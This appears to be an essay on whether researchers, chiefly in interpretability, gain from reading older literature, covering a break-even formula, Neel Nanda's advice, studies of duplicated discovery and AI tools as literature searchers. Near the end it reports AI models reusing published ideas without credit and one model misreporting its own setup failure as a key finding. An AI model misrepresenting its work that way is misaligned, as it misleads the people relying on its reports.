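Reading takes time, and a search often turns up nothing useful. Suppose a search takes r days, finds a usable remedy with probability p, and saves s days when it does. It pays off on average if

p × s > r

If a remedy found in the literature would save half of an eight-week project, or 20 working days, a two-day search for it is worthwhile when it succeeds more than one time in ten. Before a three-day exercise, the same search would have to succeed more than two times in three, even if the remedy saved all three days.

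The formula leaves out the possibility that reading does harm. Researchers who borrow a method from older papers can also adopt its assumptions. Language-model researchers took the L1 penalty from the literature, and the shrinkage came with it. Those who passed over ICA after 2023 may well have read a published comparison in which autoencoders did better. Someone who had never seen that comparison might have tried ICA again sooner.

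In a 1991 laboratory study of how earlier solutions influence new designs, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students design problems and showed some of them an example solution first. Those students copied more of the example's features into their own designs, including plainly flawed ones. The tasks were short and the examples deliberately bad, so the effect on a researcher who reads ten good papers over a month could be much smaller.

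Deriving a result again also tests it. The Gated autoencoders paper, for example, gives nearly the same diagnosis of what was wrong with encoders as Konda and colleagues gave ten years earlier. If the two diagnoses were independent, their agreement is better evidence that the problem is general than a citation would have been. But a researcher can get most of this benefit by reading the earlier paper and deliberately repeating the experiment, which also lets everyone know that it's a replication.

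### What Neel Nanda tells new researchers

Casper remembered safety researchers advising junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability start with Neel Nanda's published advice, so it is a good place to check this. An older guide, *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, recommends spending at least a third of one's time writing code and experimenting with models, which leaves plenty of time for reading.

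Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) advises newcomers to spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics and then learn by doing research. Nanda describes spending months reading papers before writing any code as a common mistake among academic types. The guide recommends following the basics with two to four weeks of projects, each lasting one to five days, and not worrying about their novelty.

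The advice changes for longer projects. Nanda says that people in the field often repeat published work by accident, and that they have much less excuse now that language models can do literature reviews: "Check first!" Deliberate replication is fine. Nanda adds that a researcher who doesn't know the standard baselines and pitfalls will not convince anyone.

Casper's recollection therefore fits only the first few weeks of this programme. The change of advice is also consistent with the break-even calculation, in which spending two days on a search is rarely worthwhile before a three-day exercise but often is before a project of several months.

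Nanda also warns against believing everything one reads, because many papers are misleading or false and the field has fads. He suspects that at least one paper he recently co-wrote is misleading or false. Newcomers who catch up through the literature often start on work that experienced researchers have already abandoned, because papers announcing a method are easier to find than evidence that people have lost interest in it. Nanda counts small refinements of sparse autoencoders, including some of his own, among these fads.

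As evidence for building first, he mentions that people entirely new to the field often publish at a leading conference after a few months under his supervision. These people passed a selective application process and meet weekly with someone who has read the papers. A good mentor can tell a student in five minutes that a result is already known, but the guide is also meant for people working alone, who have to find that out by searching.

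### Evidence from the study of science

Sociologists and economists have studied duplicated and forgotten discoveries since well before AI safety existed. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. Of these, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. About a fifth of the duplicates occurred within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more.

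Reading could hardly have prevented duplicates within a year, because the earlier discovery had barely appeared in print. When the gap was ten years, some of the scientists could have avoided the work by reading. Merton stressed that discoveries tend to come when a field is ready for them, which is a reason to treat the delays in the table as upper bounds. He also thought some of the duplication was useful, since an idea that several people find independently is less likely to get lost. But his collection consisted of known duplicates, so it can't show what share of all research is duplicated or how many months of work the duplication took.

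Don Swanson, an information scientist, studied the opposite situation, which he called undiscovered public knowledge: two literatures each contain half of an answer, and nobody has combined them. His best-known case, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. One set of papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and over-reactive vessels. Another reported that fish oil improved all three. The two sets rarely cited each other, and Swanson suggested that fish oil might help.

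A trial with 32 patients followed in 1989. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cooling no longer triggered attacks in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve. The numbers are tiny, but the prediction came from reading alone. This one case doesn't show how often such predictions fail. Any two large literatures share some terms, and most of the possible connections between them are presumably worthless.

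Medicine also offers better evidence about duplication, because it is fairly clear when two trials test the same thing. In 1992 Joseph Lau and others reanalyzed 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in heart attack patients, adding the trials one at a time in order of date. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results showed that the drug saved lives. Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients by 1988 and barely changed the estimated benefit.

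In 2011, Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman checked how often researchers cite earlier trials of the same treatment for the same condition. They used 1,523 trials that reviewers had already grouped by question, so they knew which earlier trials each report could have cited. The typical report cited about a fifth of those trials, and the median number cited was two, regardless of how many there were.

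Studies of citation age lack this kind of denominator. But it still doesn't show that the researchers were unaware of the other trials, and some of the extra streptokinase trials may have been needed to persuade doctors or to find out which patients benefited most. Interpretability has no equivalent count, and two papers in that field seldom address exactly the same question.

Other researchers have looked for papers that went unnoticed for a long time. Qing Ke and others (2015) scored 22 million papers by how late their recognition came. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, c₀, to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the actual citations fell below the line in each year until then:

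B = Σ (line at year t − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

A paper whose citations climb steadily to their peak scores zero. A paper with no citations in its first ten years and ten citations in the eleventh scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Ke and his colleagues found that the scores form a long tail, with no clear boundary between ordinary papers and these "sleeping beauties". Many of the highest-scoring papers became important in a different discipline from the one they were published in, as k-sparse autoencoders did when they moved from images to language models.

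This measure can mislead, because a late rise in citations can also mean that people started crediting a source for something they already knew. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, the usual source for principal component analysis, is one of the highest scorers, and its citations took off only around 2002. By then, statisticians had been using the method for decades, having learned it from other papers and from textbooks.

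The economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation has to learn more than the last before it reaches the frontier of its field, and responds by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams. In US patent data, he found that the number of inventors per patent was growing by about 17% per decade, and that inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

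Longer training and larger teams could have other causes, such as the way funders award grants. But if Jones is right, telling everyone to read more is a poor remedy, because the amount researchers have to learn is already growing. Recruiting a colleague from the older field may be easier. For example, people who had helped develop K-FAC brought influence functions to language models.

None of this research compares scientists who read the older work before they started with similar scientists who didn't, so it can't show how much time the reading saves.

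### AI systems as readers

AI tools could change the balance by making the search faster. If a search takes an hour instead of two days, it needs to succeed only about one time in 24 to save time on average for the three-day exercise in the earlier calculation.

An early demonstration came in October 2025 and became famous mainly because of how people described it. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then listed ten problems marked as open that the model had found solutions to, and eleven more on which it had made partial progress. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president,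 announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). The model had found papers that already contained the solutions. On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem (Ha, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*, 2025). Weil deleted the post.

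The episode was embarrassing, but it showed how much published work even an interested specialist can miss. A specialist had kept the list of Erdős problems in public, where other mathematicians could correct it, and it still lacked at least ten published solutions. Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding or combining existing results. Models have since proved open problems outright, so the episode doesn't show what they can do in mathematics now.

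Mathematics suits this kind of search because an Erdős problem has an exact statement, and a mathematician can check whether a paper proves it. A problem like "most of our latents never switch on" is much vaguer, and the paper that helps may use the term "hidden units" and concern pictures of handwritten digits. A language model may well be good at translating between such vocabularies, which would make it particularly useful for finding ideas that have been renamed. But it would be harder than in mathematics to tell a real match from a superficial one.

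The amount of material to search has also grown quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint server that covers physics, mathematics and several other subjects as well as computer science. Submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Spending five seconds on each new title would now take 56 hours a month.

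Boboris attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools that make research faster. AI is thus making the literature both easier to search and larger. Which effect matters more for a given researcher depends on how many of the new papers are worth finding, which submission counts don't measure.

A search tool must also judge what it finds, and the evidence that it can do this reliably is less encouraging. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reports that small changes to the set-up of the evaluation can produce very different verdicts from language models. Even if a tool's verdict is unreliable, the researcher can read the similar papers it lists, so a list is much more useful than a bare statement that nobody has tried the idea.

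### Reuse without acknowledgement

The same difficulty affects research ideas written by models. In 2024 Chenglei Si and others recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write or review proposals, and the reviewers rated the machine-written ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) suspected that reviewers who judge novelty by impression might miss copying. They gave 13 experts 50 machine-written research documents and asked them to look for existing work that each one resembled.

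The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased a published method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed the matches with the original authors. These documents did not credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying because it was of ideas rather than wording. Most of the other documents also resembled earlier work to some degree.

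The study has no human comparison group. Experts who searched this hard through 50 proposals by doctoral students would also find some overlap, and some of it would be innocent. The models date from 2024 or early 2025. Still, the result shows that a test of novelty depends heavily on whether the judges look for a precedent.

More recent models still have this problem. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own work, grading them as it would an employee. None of the six models in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, met that standard, and on research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas. This helps a team that wants a known remedy, provided the model cites the source. Without the source, the team can't look up the idea's known failures and may publish the idea as its own.

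In an earlier round of the same tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This suggests that when ideas are easy to generate, the time goes into making the experiments work. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. Knowing more papers would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, although anyone familiar with random-network controls might have asked whether the set-up alone could explain the result.

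These evaluations measure whether AI systems find papers, judge novelty or produce good plans. They don't measure how much sooner a research team finishes or how many duplicate projects it avoids. Measuring those effects would take a trial that randomly assigns who gets the literature search. Training programmes such as MATS would suit such a trial because they regularly take in groups of new researchers. Organisers could give a random half of each group a report on older work before its members choose their projects. Experts from the older fields could then count the projects that repeat published results, without knowing who had received the report.
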